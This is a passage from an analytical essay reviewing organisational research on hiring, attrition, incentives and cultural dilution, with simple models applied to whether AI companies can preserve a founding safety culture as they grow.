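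Billsberry's own study is a more direct test. He collected the values of 621 applicants for graduate jobs at nine British utility companies, and those of other students looking for work through university careers services at the same time. Senior managers described their companies' values. Applicants matched the company's values better than other students did at one of the seven companies he could compare. When he compared applicants only with students who wanted the same type of work, such as accounting or engineering, none of the fourteen comparisons showed a significant difference, and in five the students who had not applied matched better. Heads of careers services told him that graduates usually choose a type of job and then apply wherever the salary and location suit them.

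Some of his groups were very small, one with only six applicants, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. Such an effect would also be hard to find among utilities, because few graduates can have had a clear idea of how one electricity company's values differed from another's. An AI company that talks publicly about preventing catastrophe tells applicants much more about its values. Still, many applicants may just want to do machine-learning research and may have sent the same application to every large laboratory.

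### Who stays

Bretz and Dreher tested the attrition claim with the records of a multinational oil company. Between 1964 and 1966 the company hired 529 managers, professionals and technical staff and gave them a personality test with ten scales. Of these, 112 left within three years, 110 after three or four years and 133 later, while 174 were still there after fifteen years. If misfits leave, those who stayed should have had different average scores from those who left, or scores that varied less. Bretz and Dreher found no significant difference in either the average or the spread of scores on any scale.

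The researchers claimed that they could have detected virtually any effect, but their calculation counted the same employees several times. Given the true sizes of the four groups, they had just under a 50% chance of detecting an effect that explained 1% of the variation, and more than an 80% chance of detecting one that explained 2%. So the study makes a moderate effect of personality on departures unlikely, at least in that company, but it could have missed a small one. The company had also selected these employees before the study began, and may already have turned away the worst misfits.

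Two other studies in Billsberry's review had similar results. Jordan, Herriot and Chalmers (1991) compared 344 managers in four British organisations and found signs of attraction and selection. But senior managers, who had presumably been through more of the cycle, were no closer to their organisation's typical personality than junior ones. Denton (1999) studied 87 women who managed branches of a bookselling chain and found no link between length of service and similarity of personality. Billsberry suspected this was because the managers rarely met. If he is right, a company with offices in several countries may develop a separate culture in each.

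Jackson and colleagues did find that misfits leave more often, though the effect was small. Of the 625 executives on the teams in 1985, 35% had left by 1988. Those who differed from their teammates in education or in experience outside finance were more likely to leave. These differences explained about 4% of the variation in who left, on top of the 3% that age explained. The records did not distinguish resignations from dismissals, but Schneider's theory covers both.

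### Personality, values and beliefs about risk

Nearly all these studies measured personality or background. A founder who wants to keep a safety culture cares more about what people value and how dangerous they think the firm's work is. The scale closest to caution in the oil company's test was restraint, which separates serious, deliberate people from carefree, impulsive ones. The average score was 19.6 among everyone hired and 20.1 among those who stayed fifteen years, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. But restraint may not reflect concern for safety, since a deliberate engineer may think mainly about her own career and an impulsive one may be the person who says that a test result looks wrong.

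People who share the same values can also disagree about risk. Two engineers may both care more about human life than about profit, but one thinks a new product is harmless and the other thinks it could kill people. The first will approve a release that the second would block, and an interviewer who asks only about values may hire both. Beliefs about danger also probably change faster than temperament, so a firm could choose its people carefully and still see them worry less with each year without an accident.

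Bretz and Dreher advised researchers to stop studying similarity of personality and to measure values, attitudes and interests instead, partly because a firm can share a person's values but hardly their temperament. Jennifer Chatman and her colleagues had more success with values, finding that the match between people's values and their employer's predicted their satisfaction and whether they left. That makes it more plausible that a safety-minded firm would lose people who do not share its priorities. But Billsberry also measured values and found no effect at the attraction stage. All these researchers asked about general working values, not beliefs about catastrophic risk.

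Occupation complicates the case further, because people with different personalities and values choose different occupations, as Jackson and Chung (2008) point out in *The People Make the Place Complicated*. An apparent clash of personalities within a firm may therefore be a contest between occupations for money and status. *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process* (1998), a study of 681 people in five organisations, suggests that a trait that would otherwise be out of place in an organisation may suit it because of the person's occupation. Jordan and his co-authors also found differences between departments of the same organisation, as if each reproduced its own mix of people. A safety team might therefore go on hiring people like its first members for years while the sales department hires people like its own. A research company that adds a sales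 department also changes its overall mix of people, even if its hiring standards stay the same.

### When the founders' kind become the misfits

In Schneider's theory, the people who leave are those who are unlike their colleagues, whether or not they are careless. Attrition may well protect the founders' culture by removing people who do not share it, but only while most of the staff are like the founders.

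Jackson and colleagues tested whether the bankers' own traits or their differences from teammates predicted who left. People with more education or wider experience might have left because they could easily find other jobs. But when the researchers analyzed both together, the differences still predicted who left, while no trait except age did. A doctorate, for example, was linked to leaving only when an executive's colleagues lacked one.

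They measured how different a person was by taking the square root of the average squared difference between that person and each teammate. The same formula shows how hiring can change who the misfits are. Suppose a firm has ten employees. Eight score 8 for caution, and two newcomers score 4. Each newcomer's distance from the rest is √(8 × 4² ÷ 9), or about 3.8, while each cautious employee's is about 1.9. The firm then hires 40 more people, who all score 4. The eight cautious employees are now about 3.7 from the rest, and everyone else is about 1.6. The pressure to leave has moved from the less cautious newcomers to the founders' earliest colleagues, even though nobody's views have changed.

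Once this has happened, the cycle works against the founders. Each cautious employee who leaves makes the others slightly more isolated and leaves one fewer cautious person to interview applicants. Cautious applicants who hear about the departures may conclude that they would not last there either. The run of resignations by safety researchers at OpenAI fits this pattern, though it could have other causes.

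The change may come before or after people like the founders fall below half of the staff. Most people compare themselves with the people they work with every day, so a cautious engineer on a like-minded safety team may be content long after cautious people have become a minority in the company. Employees also learn who fits by seeing whom the firm rewards. Schneider gave the example of a construction worker who lays more roof tiles than anyone else by ignoring the safety guidelines, and is praised most for it. He warned that colleagues would find this unfair. The careful ones might also conclude that they are in the wrong firm. If the founders promote careful people instead, careless employees may still feel like misfits even when they are the majority.

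A firm with a fairly even mix may lose people of both kinds. In the banking study, variety within the team explained 22% of the differences in turnover between teams, although with so few teams about 8% could have been due to chance. Jackson and colleagues had considered that variety might make everybody uncomfortable, including people close to the average. If both careful and careless employees are leaving, the culture may therefore be shifting from one group's to the other's, and a founder could easily mistake this for ordinary turnover.

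### The price of similarity

Schneider worried that a firm of like-minded people would settle into a narrow niche and eventually decay. Such similarity may endanger a safety culture sooner, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same hazards.

Suppose three reviewers check every product, and each misses one hazard in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same hazard 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they think so alike that they always miss the same hazards, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. The reviewers may care equally about safety in both cases, so a firm that hires only for commitment to safety would not notice the difference.

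Similarity may also reduce dissent. An employee who doubts what her colleagues believe is less like them, and so more likely to leave. This is true of people who think the founders worry too much and of people who think they worry about the wrong danger. A firm can lose the second kind of critic while its leaders are pleased with how united it is.

According to Jackson and Chung, workforce diversity can increase conflict and turnover and make groups less cohesive, but researchers have also linked it to greater innovation, better strategic decisions and better company performance. These outcomes do not include accidents or safety decisions, so the idea that varied teams also notice more hazards is reasonable but remains an inference.

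Schneider's remedy was to recruit and keep some people who do not accept the firm's norms and will push it to change. He later suggested that people should agree on goals but not on methods, which suits a safety-minded firm better. Such a firm benefits from an engineer who thinks its tests would miss the worst failures. But recruiting people who do not accept its norms could also bring in an engineer who thinks testing is pointless, and testing is a norm the founders would want to keep.

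Where a firm recruits seems to affect how alike its leaders are. The banks in Jackson and colleagues' study filled 43% of vacancies on their top teams from within. Those that relied more on insiders had teams that were more alike in age, business education, outside experience and military service, though the correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.30. Promoting insiders preserves what they learned from the founders, but a firm that also hires some senior safety staff from aviation or medicine is more likely to find the hazards its own people overlook.

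Hiring for fit can also produce similarity that nobody wanted. Schneider still recommended it in 2020, but he meant fit with the job, the firm's goals and its ways of working. He wanted firms to assess that fit with validated tests, simulations and structured interviews, and every hiring manager to review a checklist of characteristics that should not affect the decision, such as race, gender and age. Without safeguards like these, an interviewer trying to judge an applicant's commitment to safety may instead judge whether the applicant resembles her friends. Jackson and Chung note that background is only weakly related to psychological traits, so having attended the same university would be weak evidence of that commitment.

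Schneider's theory implies that the critics he wanted firms to hire will be among the first to leave. Senior critics may be less likely to go. Being different from teammates explained 6% of the variation in who left among the bankers just below the top rank, and 2% among chairmen, vice-chairmen, presidents and chief executives. The 2% was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. A firm that wants to keep someone who questions its safety methods may do better to put her in charge of a department than to leave her as the only critic in someone else's.

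## The case that incentives outweigh founders and recruits

Putting a critic in charge of a department may keep her at the firm, but it also changes what the firm rewards her for. She now has a budget to defend and release dates to meet, so she may raise fewer objections. People who put incentives first expect most employees to respond to rewards and demands in the same way, whoever founded the firm and however carefully it hired them.

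### Strong situations

Alison Davis-Blake and Jeffrey Pfeffer made the psychological version of this argument in *Just a Mirage* (1989). Researchers had recently revived the idea that dispositions, the stable tendencies people carry from one setting to another, explain much of what people think and do at work. Davis-Blake and Pfeffer replied that dispositions explain little because organisations are strong situations, which leave little room for individual differences to affect behaviour. Schneider had claimed nearly the opposite in 1987.

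The idea of a strong situation comes from the personality psychologist Walter Mischel. A situation is strong when nearly everyone interprets it in the same way, knows how to respond, has good reason to respond that way and is able to. Timid and reckless drivers both stop at a red light, though they would drive differently on an empty road with no speed limit. Job descriptions, deadlines, supervisors and pay have a somewhat similar effect at work. Davis-Blake and Pfeffer also thought that an organisation can alter people's dispositions over time, so the character a firm hires for may change after people join.

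Much of the dispute was about job satisfaction. In 1985, Barry Staw and Jerry Ross reported that it stayed fairly stable over several years, even when people changed employer. Tim Newton and Tony Keenan, in *Further Analyses of the Dispositional Argument in Organizational Behavior*, studied young engineers who were moving from university to a first job or from one employer to another. The engineers' attitudes appeared stable in correlations but not in t tests, which compare averages.

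Both results can be true at once. Suppose three engineers score 4, 6 and 8 for caution when they join a firm, and 2, 4 and 6 three years later. The correlation between the two sets of scores is perfect, because the engineers are still in the same order and the same distance apart. But their average has fallen from 6 to 4. So the unusually cautious people a firm hires may still be its most cautious employees years later, even though they have become less cautious along with everybody else.

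A later review, *The (affective) dispositional approach to job satisfaction*, suggests that dispositions may be useful in choosing employees, but reports little evidence that they limit what an employer can achieve by changing the situation. But this research is mostly about how people feel about their jobs, so it can't settle whether incentives make careful people careless.

### What piece rates did at Safelite Glass

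Economists have better evidence about behaviour, because some firms record what each worker produces. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996) studied Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windscreens in the United States. During 1994 and 1995, the company moved its installers from an hourly wage to a piece rate averaging about $20 per piece of glass fitted, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Because Safelite introduced the scheme gradually, most installers worked under both systems. Lazear had 19 months of records on 3,707 people.

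Lazear first compared output under the two systems across all installers, adjusting for the month and year because storms and heavy driving break more windscreens. He then compared each installer's output only with that same installer's earlier output, which removes any effect of a changed workforce and leaves the incentive effect. He measured output on a logarithmic scale, on which a difference of d means a rise of e^d − 1.

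| Source of the change | Difference in log output | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.36 | 43% |
| Same installers working differently | 0.20 | 22% |
| Remainder, mostly a changed workforce | 0.16 | 17% |

The percentages compound (1.22 × 1.17 ≈ 1.43). In his 1996 paper, Lazear treats the logarithmic figures as percentage gains of 36% and 20%, a common shortcut that understates large changes. The published version (2000), which has the same title, gives a total of 44%. Some of the remainder may also reflect differences between the branches that switched early and those that switched late.

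*People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025), a review of research on pay and hiring, describes the Safelite gain as "largely driven by sorting". But slightly more than half of the gain in the 1996 figures (0.20 of the 0.36) came from the same people working differently.

The sorting seems to have happened mainly through departures. About 3.5% of installers left each month over the whole period, and the switch to piece rates raised the monthly rate by about 0.7 percentage points. Productive installers became less likely to leave relative to slow ones. The evidence that Safelite also attracted better recruits is weaker. People it hired after the switch fitted 3.00 units a day, while those it had hired earlier fitted 3.17 under the same piece rates. Lazear argued that the newcomers' inexperience more than explained the gap.

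Paid sick hours, by contrast, fell by almost 60% but hardly changed for any given worker. Nearly all of the fall occurred because the workers who left took more sick leave than the workers who joined. So the share of a change that comes from turnover, rather than from existing workers acting differently, can vary by behaviour, even within one firm and one pay scheme. If an AI company began to reward fast releases, its existing engineers might work faster, while safety objections might fall mostly because people who used to object had left.

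Safelite could also punish careless work. A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon, and the company knew who had fitted it. The installer had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before taking another paid job. Under another arrangement, a randomly chosen colleague from the same shop did the repair without pay. Colleagues knew whose mistake it was and pressed anyone who caused too many repairs to improve or resign.

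Safety judgement at an AI company is much harder to reward or punish in this way. The harm from a bad decision may appear years later, dozens of people may have contributed to the decision, and none of them could pay for the damage. The Safelite study found measurable incentive and sorting effects, but it doesn't show how large either would be for people whose job is to decide whether a product is safe.

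### Pay and professional judgement

Doctors are a closer comparison. They train for years, most presumably care about their patients, and outsiders often can't tell whether a treatment was necessary. Hoffman and Stanton describe how, in 1997, Medicare, the American health programme for older people, redrew the regions it used to set fees, raising fees in some places and lowering them in others. Jeffrey Clemens and Joshua Gottlieb estimated that a 10% rise in fees led doctors to supply about 15% more care in the long run. Much of the response was in elective procedures, where doctors have more discretion.

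More care may have helped some of those patients, but a study of caesarean births by Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi is more worrying. They found that mothers who were doctors were 7–8% less likely to have a caesarean than other highly educated patients. The gap was wider in hospitals that gave doctors a financial reason to operate. A likely explanation is that money influences a doctor's advice more when the patient can't check it.

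This is better evidence than Safelite that incentives can sway the judgement of people who take their duties seriously. It also suggests that the effect may be modest. If financial incentives overwhelmed professional norms, the difference between patients who could check the advice and patients who couldn't would probably have been much larger. But even a slight shift towards approval may lead a safety reviewer to approve a release that should have waited.

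### Firms that outlast their managers

If incentives matter more than people, a firm should be able to lose its founders and carry on much as before. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (*Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, 2009) followed 50 venture-backed firms that later went public. They compared each firm's early business plan with its listing documents, typically from about three years later, and with an annual report from about three years after that.

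Only one of the 50 firms changed its main line of business, but managers changed much more often. At the time of the listing, 72% of the chief executives had held the job when the firm wrote its business plan. By the later annual report, available for 32 of the firms, 44% had. Among the next four most senior executives, about half of those at the listing had been there when the plan was written, as had about a quarter of those at the annual report.

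Kaplan and colleagues trace this stability to assets that don't depend on particular people. Firms that started with more patents, equipment and other transferable assets later replaced more of their managers. About half of the business plans stressed the expertise of the firm's people, but only 16% of the firms still did so when they went public. An AI developer's trained models are also assets that can stay with the firm after the people who made them leave. Founders may therefore be easiest to replace once they have built something valuable.

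A line of business can persist without its founders because customers pay for the product and other people can learn to make it. This counts against the idea that a firm's character leaves with its people, and it fits imprinting quite well, since the firms settled on a business early and kept to it. But a line of business is not a culture, and a car maker can keep making cars long after its managers have lost interest in safety. In the Stanford study, about half of the firms changed some part of their employment blueprint within a few years. The samples differ, but a founder's choice of product seems more likely to last than their way of treating people.

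All 50 firms eventually listed, so the sample leaves out any that collapsed after changing their business or losing their founders. In an earlier version of the study, *What Are Firms?* (2005), the three economists also warned that venture capitalists may choose companies that depend little on any particular person. They later checked every non-financial start-up that listed in 2004, with or without venture capital, and found that only 7.5% had changed their line of business. When they listed, 49% of the venture-backed firms and 61% of the others had a founder as chief executive.

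### What a stock-market listing does to researchers

A stock market listing brings a firm new owners, a daily share price and, for many employees, the first chance to sell their shares. Shai Bernstein studied how listing affects firms' research in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). Simply comparing listed firms with private ones would have been misleading, because firms often list at a particular stage, perhaps just after their best invention.

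Bernstein instead compared firms that had applied to list in the United States and gone ahead with firms that had applied and then withdrawn. Firms with poor prospects may be more likely to withdraw, so he used movements in the NASDAQ share index in the two months after each application. A fall in the market makes a firm more likely to withdraw, whatever the quality of its research. If two similar firms apply six months apart and the market drops after only one application, any resulting difference in whether they list is largely luck. The method works as long as the market's movement in those two months has no lasting effect on a firm's research except through the decision to list.

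He found that listing lowered the quality of the firms' own inventions, which he measured by how often later patents cited them. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The listed firms kept innovating by hiring new inventors and buying inventions from outside, but they relied less on the people and projects they had started with.

The departures are a sorting effect. The lower productivity of those who stayed looks more like an incentive effect, although losing good colleagues could also explain part of it. Bernstein measured patents rather than caution, so his study doesn't show whether listed firms become less safe. It does suggest that a change of ownership can drive away early technical staff and change the work of those who stay within a few years. Researchers who care about safety would be vulnerable to the same pressures if investors saw their work as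 slow to pay off.

### How a sincere firm might give way

Together, these ideas make a case against relying on founders and recruits to keep an AI company safe. The company needs investors to pay for its next model, and they expect a return. If a rival releases first, customers may choose its model instead. The founders can resist the pressure to release for a while, but each delay makes it harder to raise money and keep the researchers they need.

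These pressures reach employees through promotion, which can change who runs a firm even if its hiring stays the same. A firm might have 100 engineers who build products and 100 who test them. If it promotes 10% of the builders and 5% of the testers each year, because finished products are easier to see, two-thirds of its new managers will be builders. Those managers then judge the next candidates for promotion.

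People also adapt, and they can do so sincerely. A tester who joined to prevent accidents agrees to shorten one test because the new model closely resembles the last. Nothing goes wrong, so the shorter test becomes normal, and a year later she agrees to shorten it again. She may also come to believe that the firm must stay ahead of less careful rivals to do any good. She still cares about safety, and would truthfully say so in an interview, but she now approves releases she would once have blocked. Colleagues who can't accept the change leave, and their replacements learn the shorter test as the standard one.

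Each step in the argument is plausible, and the studies of installers, doctors and inventors give some support to the idea that people respond to rewards or leave. But none of those studies followed safety staff through such a change. The argument also assumes that rewards at an AI company consistently favour release. A company that has a serious accident could lose its customers, its licence to operate or its insurance, and investors who expect that may reward caution.

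### What founders can still choose

The incentives inside a firm don't all come from the market. At Safelite, a windscreen company, new managers replaced hourly wages with piece rates. Profits rose, and Lazear concluded that the old pay system had been the wrong one. Competition had allowed Safelite to keep it until then. Founders may similarly be able to accept lower profits for the sake of caution, though a company that must keep raising billions of dollars probably has less freedom to do so than Safelite had. Bernstein found that the harm to innovation was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that secure leaders can resist some of the pressure from shareholders.

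Paying staff in shares may also be a weaker incentive than it looks. Lazear (2003), in *Output-Based Pay*, pointed out that one employee among many gains very little from her own effort when her pay depends on the whole firm's profits. Suppose 5,000 employees hold equal stakes that together make up 10% of a company. If one engineer skips a test and so adds $1 million to the company's value, her own stake rises by $20, which gives her almost no financial reason to skip it.

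The sums are different for a major release. If it adds $10 billion to the company's value, each employee gains $200,000 on paper, and a founder with a 2% stake gains $200 million. An ordinary engineer still has little power over the decision, but she has a reason to hope the release is approved, which may affect how she reads an ambiguous test result. The founder has both the larger reward and the power to approve the release. The incentive argument is therefore strongest for founders, whose sincerity the other theories rely on.

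People also differ in how they respond to the same reward. Hoffman and Stanton describe an experiment by Christina Brown and Tahir Andrabi in a chain of private schools in Pakistan. Teachers first said how much of their annual pay rise they wanted to depend on performance, and the researchers then assigned some schools a fixed rise and others a performance-based one. Under performance pay, measured pupil learning rose by 0.09 standard deviations among teachers who had wanted it, but by only 0.01 among those who had wanted a fixed rise. Some classrooms also became harsher under performance pay, with more pressure on pupils and more shouting, mainly where the teacher had not wanted it.

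So the effect of an incentive depends partly on whom a firm has hired. A reviewer who cares little for bonuses may keep blocking releases after the firm starts to pay for speed. But under the Pakistani scheme, classrooms suffered most where the teachers gained least. Careful staff under a release bonus might similarly become demoralised and do worse work without releasing anything faster.

Rewarding safety directly is hard because a firm can seldom measure it. Reviewers paid for each objection may raise trivial ones, and reviewers paid when no accident occurs may keep quiet about near misses. Manufacturers met a milder form of this problem as their work became more complex. In a study that the National Bureau of Economic Research summarises in *The Decline of 'Piece Rate' Compensation in Manufacturing*, Susan Helper, Morris Kleiner and Yingchun Wang linked the decline of piece rates to modern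 production systems. Modern factories may need workers to plan, solve problems and work in teams, which employers find harder to observe than the output of a single product.

A firm can protect work it can't measure by weakening the rewards for work it can. Hoffman and Stanton discuss a large international law firm that did this. Strong rewards for measured output had encouraged its lawyers to focus on billable hours at the expense of mentoring and the firm's culture. An AI company could similarly pay its engineers and reviewers salaries that don't depend on release dates. Ambiguous safety decisions would then be closer to Mischel's weak situations, in which character has more influence on behavior, so the company would depend more on having hired people who are careful without a bonus for it.

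## How fast growth dilutes a founding culture

A firm that relies on people who are careful without a bonus needs enough of them, and after a few years of fast growth most of its staff are new. How far this dilutes the founders' values is partly a matter of proportions. Let early staff make up a share s of the workforce. If a share p of them hold the founding values, and a share q of newcomers do, the share of the whole firm that holds those values is:

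x = sp + (1 − s)q

Take 940 early staff in a firm of 5,300, which are approximate headcounts for Anthropic at two dates. Early staff are then at most 940 ÷ 5,300 = 17.7% of the workforce, and less if any have left. The values of p and q here are invented. If 90% of early staff and 40% of newcomers hold the founding values, then:

x = 0.177 × 0.9 + 0.823 × 0.4 ≈ 0.49

The share of staff who hold the founding values has fallen from nine in ten to just under half. If a fifth of the early staff then leave and newcomers replace them, s falls to 14.2% and the share holding the founding values falls to about 47%. It would still be about 47% even if all 188 leavers had held those values. But the formula counts every employee equally, and some of those 188 may have run teams or trained dozens of recruits, so the real loss could be much larger.

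By this stage, q (for newcomers) affects the total far more than p (for early staff). Raising p by ten percentage points adds 1.8 points to the total, while raising q by ten adds 8.2. Newcomers' values began to matter more when the firm passed 1,880 people and newcomers outnumbered early staff. The table gives the total for other invented figures for p and q, with early staff at 17.7% of the firm.

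| Early staff who hold the values (p) | q = 20% | q = 40% | q = 60% | q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 29% | 45% | 62% | 78% |
| 90% | 32% | 49% | 65% | 82% |
| 100% | 34% | 51% | 67% | 84% |

In this arithmetic, growth does no harm if newcomers hold the founding values as often as early staff do. The share of all staff who hold the values falls by (1 − s)(p − q), where s is the early staff's share of the firm, p is the share of early staff who hold the values, and q is the share of newcomers who do. A founder who wants to grow quickly therefore has to worry mostly about the gap between p and q, which depends on who applies and how well the firm screens them.

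Early staff may be overrepresented among the people who make the important decisions. If they are 60 of the 100 people with a say over releases, then with the same p and q, 70% of that group hold the founding values, compared with 49% of the whole firm. Founders can maintain that share for some time by promoting their early colleagues. This protects decisions that reach those 100 people, but it does less for the many small decisions that never reach them, such as whether an engineer mentions an odd test result.

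### Learning, forgetting and growth

So far nobody has changed their mind after joining. In practice some newcomers will take on the founders' values and some people who held them will stop. Let a be the fraction of people without the values who adopt them each year, and b the fraction of people with the values who lose them. If nobody joins or leaves, the share settles where gains equal losses:

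a(1 − x) = bx, so x = a ÷ (a + b)

With invented rates of a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the balance is 75%. The diluted firm at 49% would climb to 59% after one year and 69% after three, while a firm that began at 90% would fall towards the same 75%. The starting point doesn't affect the balance, so in this simple version the founders have a lasting effect only if they change a or b, for example by setting up training that continues after they leave.

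Now let the workforce grow by a fraction g each year. Learning adds a(1 − x), forgetting takes away bx, and recruits pull the share towards their own level by g(q − x). These three cancel out when:

x = (a + gq) ÷ (a + b + g)

If 40% of recruits arrive with the values, the balance is 75% with no growth, 63% with growth of 20% a year, 50% if the firm doubles every year and 44% if it quadruples every year. The formula is a weighted average of the level that learning alone would produce, a ÷ (a + b), with weight a + b, and the level that hiring alone would produce, q, with weight g. Hiring therefore has more weight than learning once g is greater than a + b, which here means growth of more than 40% a year.

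This firm can grow by up to 30% a year without falling below 60%. At that level, learning and forgetting together add 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 a year, while hiring at a growth rate of g subtracts g × (0.6 − 0.4). The two are equal at g = 0.3.

Replacing people who leave brings in newcomers, just as growth does. Turnover in the Stanford study of young technology firms averaged about 13% a year. At that rate, a firm that stays the same size ends each year with the same proportion of newcomers as a firm that loses nobody and grows by 15%.

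### When newcomers learn from each other

The rate of learning probably isn't constant, because newcomers learn from the people around them and in a fast-growing firm many of those people are new too. Imagine that recruits arrive without the founding values and can pick them up only from colleagues who have them. The learning rate a is then proportional to x, say a = cx, and the balance becomes:

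x = 1 − (b + g) ÷ c

With c = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the share of staff who hold the founding culture settles at 83% without growth and 50% with growth of 20% a year. With growth of 50% a year or more, it falls to zero because too few colleagues can teach the culture, even though every recruit can learn it. If 10% of recruits already hold the values, the share settles at 29% instead of zero with growth of 50% a year.

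People may also copy the majority. Suppose that once a year each employee asks three randomly chosen colleagues what they think and adopts the view that at least two of them hold. The share of employees who hold the founding values then goes from x to 3x² − 2x³, so it rises if it is above half and falls if it is below. In the first example, the share was just under 49%, so it would begin to fall slowly. If 42% of newcomers had held the values instead of 40%, the share would have started at 50.5% and begun to recover.

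The threshold in a real firm could be well above or below half, but employees probably feel some pressure to follow the majority, given Van den Steen and Li's finding about norms. This version of the model also fits imprinting better than the earlier ones, because a firm that starts on the right side of the threshold can stay there permanently.

It also shows why the pace of hiring matters as well as the total. Suppose 90% of a firm's 1,000 people hold the founding values, and 40% of its recruits do. If the firm hires 4,000 people at once, the share who hold those values drops to 50% and has no tendency to recover. If it grows by 50% a year, and staff copy the majority after each round of hiring, it has about 5,000 people after four years and the share is 65%. The share will rise if hiring stops then, but four more years of growth at 50% would take it below half. Growth can therefore wear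 down a culture that seems to be surviving it, even in a firm that never adopts the bureaucratic methods that Michael Hannan thought dangerous.

### Harrison and Carroll's simulated firms

In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll (2006) used computer simulation to study a fuller model of the same process, one that includes hiring, socialisation and turnover. They had introduced the model in a 1991 article, "Keeping the Faith", and returned to it in a 1998 article.

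Each simulated employee has a level of enculturation, which is how fully they have adopted the culture managers want. Growth and departures determine how many people the firm hires, and its selectivity determines how close recruits are to the desired culture when they arrive. Managers and co-workers then influence each employee, and what the employee has learned can fade. The simulation repeats these steps many times.

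A simplified version of the rule for socialisation is:

new level = old level + r × (average level of the people who influence her − old level)

Here r is how quickly a newcomer responds. Suppose she is at 0.4, her manager is at 1 and her co-workers average 0.5. If the manager has as much influence as all the co-workers together, the weighted average is 0.75, and with r = 0.2 she moves to 0.47. If the manager has 30 new people to look after and only a tenth of the total influence, the weighted average is 0.55 and she moves to 0.43. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate one way growth can slow learning even if managers and co-workers keep the same views.

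In a simulation, researchers can change the growth rate or selectivity and hold everything else constant, which no real firm would let them do. Harrison and Carroll simulated several stylised types of organisation, and also studied growth and decline, top management teams, mergers and terrorist networks. They concluded that entry, exit and growth are central to shaping culture, and have some surprising effects that studying socialisation alone would not reveal. *Enculturation Trajectories and Individual Attainment* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) cites Harrison and Carroll's book to support the view that organisations keep their cultures remarkably well through turnover, growth and decline.

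*The Dynamics of Cultural Influence Networks* (Harrison and Carroll, 2002) describes a version of the model in which every member influences every other to some degree, and the influence between two people changes with how culturally similar they are. The researchers varied the organisation's size, selectivity and turnover, and set the initial strength of each person's influence either according to the cohorts in which people had joined or at random. The network of influence settled into a stable pattern, with small fluctuations as people came and went. Surprisingly, when influence followed cohorts, higher turnover made the network stronger and less unequal. Cohort-based influence also made the culture more stable.

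A culture can be stable without being the founders' culture. The firm in the earlier example that doubles every year is stable at 50%. Simulated cultures may survive heavy turnover, but a founder also needs to know at what level they settle.

Turnover can strengthen or weaken a founding culture, depending on who leaves. In a hypothetical firm of 100 people, 49 hold the founding values. Twenty people leave, and eight of their 20 replacements hold the values. If the leavers held the values at the same rate as the whole firm, about 47 people now hold them. If none of the leavers held the values, the total rises to 57, and if all of them did, it falls to 37. Schneider expected people who don't fit a firm's culture to leave, which would help the founding culture while most staff share it and harm it once most don't.

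Growth can help in a similar way if recruits are more committed than existing staff. If, each year, 10% of a firm's people without the values adopt them and 20% of those with the values lose them, the share who hold them will settle at 33% without growth. If the firm doubles every year and 40% of its recruits hold the values, the share will settle at 38%. Existing staff are still losing the values faster than they adopt them, but recruits make up for the loss. The founders may therefore think the firm is preserving its culture well, and would discover the problem only when hiring slowed.

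Recruits may also be easier to influence than people who have been at the firm for years. If 40% of a group of recruits arrive with the values, 60% of the rest adopt them in their first year, and nobody loses them, 76% of the group will hold them by the end of that year. A firm that takes in many such people could end up with a stronger culture than one whose sceptics have had a decade to settle into their views.

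Harrison and Carroll's most important assumption is that the culture managers want stays as the founders set it, even when employees drift away from it. This leaves out the main worry of the incentive view, that founders will relax their own standards. If managers who once insisted on eight safety tests come to want six, and employees follow them faithfully, the workforce could be as well socialised as before but less careful. The simulations therefore bear only on whether a firm can pass on the culture its leaders want.

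The model also describes each person's culture with a single number, so it cannot represent an engineer who loves the firm's mission but thinks its tests are useless. A simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. Kitts and Trowbridge (2007), in *Shape up or ship out*, therefore ran finer experiments on a formal model of cultural transmission to test how robust earlier published conclusions were and under what conditions they held. Emery (2014), in *Opinion transmission in organizations*, simulated a narrower process, in which people ask colleagues for advice on matters where they have some discretion, and looked for the conditions in which a shared opinion outlasts the people who first held it. Many safety decisions are of this kind. An engineer who is unsure whether a test result matters will often ask whoever sits nearby, and in a fast-growing firm that person may also be new.

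### Do people bring their values or learn them?

In the formulas, this question is whether q or a matters more. Edgar Schein's Founder C apparently relied on both, since he hired assertive people and then taught them when they could defy him. The best early evidence also suggests that both matter.

Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, followed 171 newly recruited auditors in eight of the largest American accounting firms and compared their values with those of their employers. Recruits whose values matched the firm's when they joined adjusted to it more quickly. Those who went through the most vigorous socialisation came to fit the firm's values better than the others. Recruits whose values matched most closely were more satisfied and stayed longer. Chatman describes the results as giving "some support" to these three ideas.

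Auditors are a good comparison for safety staff because they check other people's work and are sometimes under pressure to approve it. But Chatman studied whether auditors shared their employer's values, not whether they were good at objecting. Her auditors were also entry-level recruits, and someone who joins an AI company after ten years at a rival may be harder to influence. In her finding on socialisation, some of the closer fit could be a cause of the vigorous socialisation rather than a result of it, because new auditors who already like a firm may take a more active part in its training and social life.

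Srivastava and colleagues obtained 10.24 million internal e-mails that 601 full-time employees of a mid-sized American technology firm had sent each other between 2009 and 2014. They measured how closely each employee's language matched that of his or her correspondents, rather than asking employees about their values.

They sorted words into categories such as pronouns, negations and emotions, so that people would not appear to fit in merely because they worked on the same project and used the same technical terms. For each employee and month, they calculated how often each category appeared in outgoing messages (O) and in incoming ones (I). They then compared the two distributions with their average, M:

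JS = ½D(O‖M) + ½D(I‖M), where D(O‖M) = Σ O log₂(O ÷ M)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The measure of cultural fit is −log(JS), so a higher score means a closer match.

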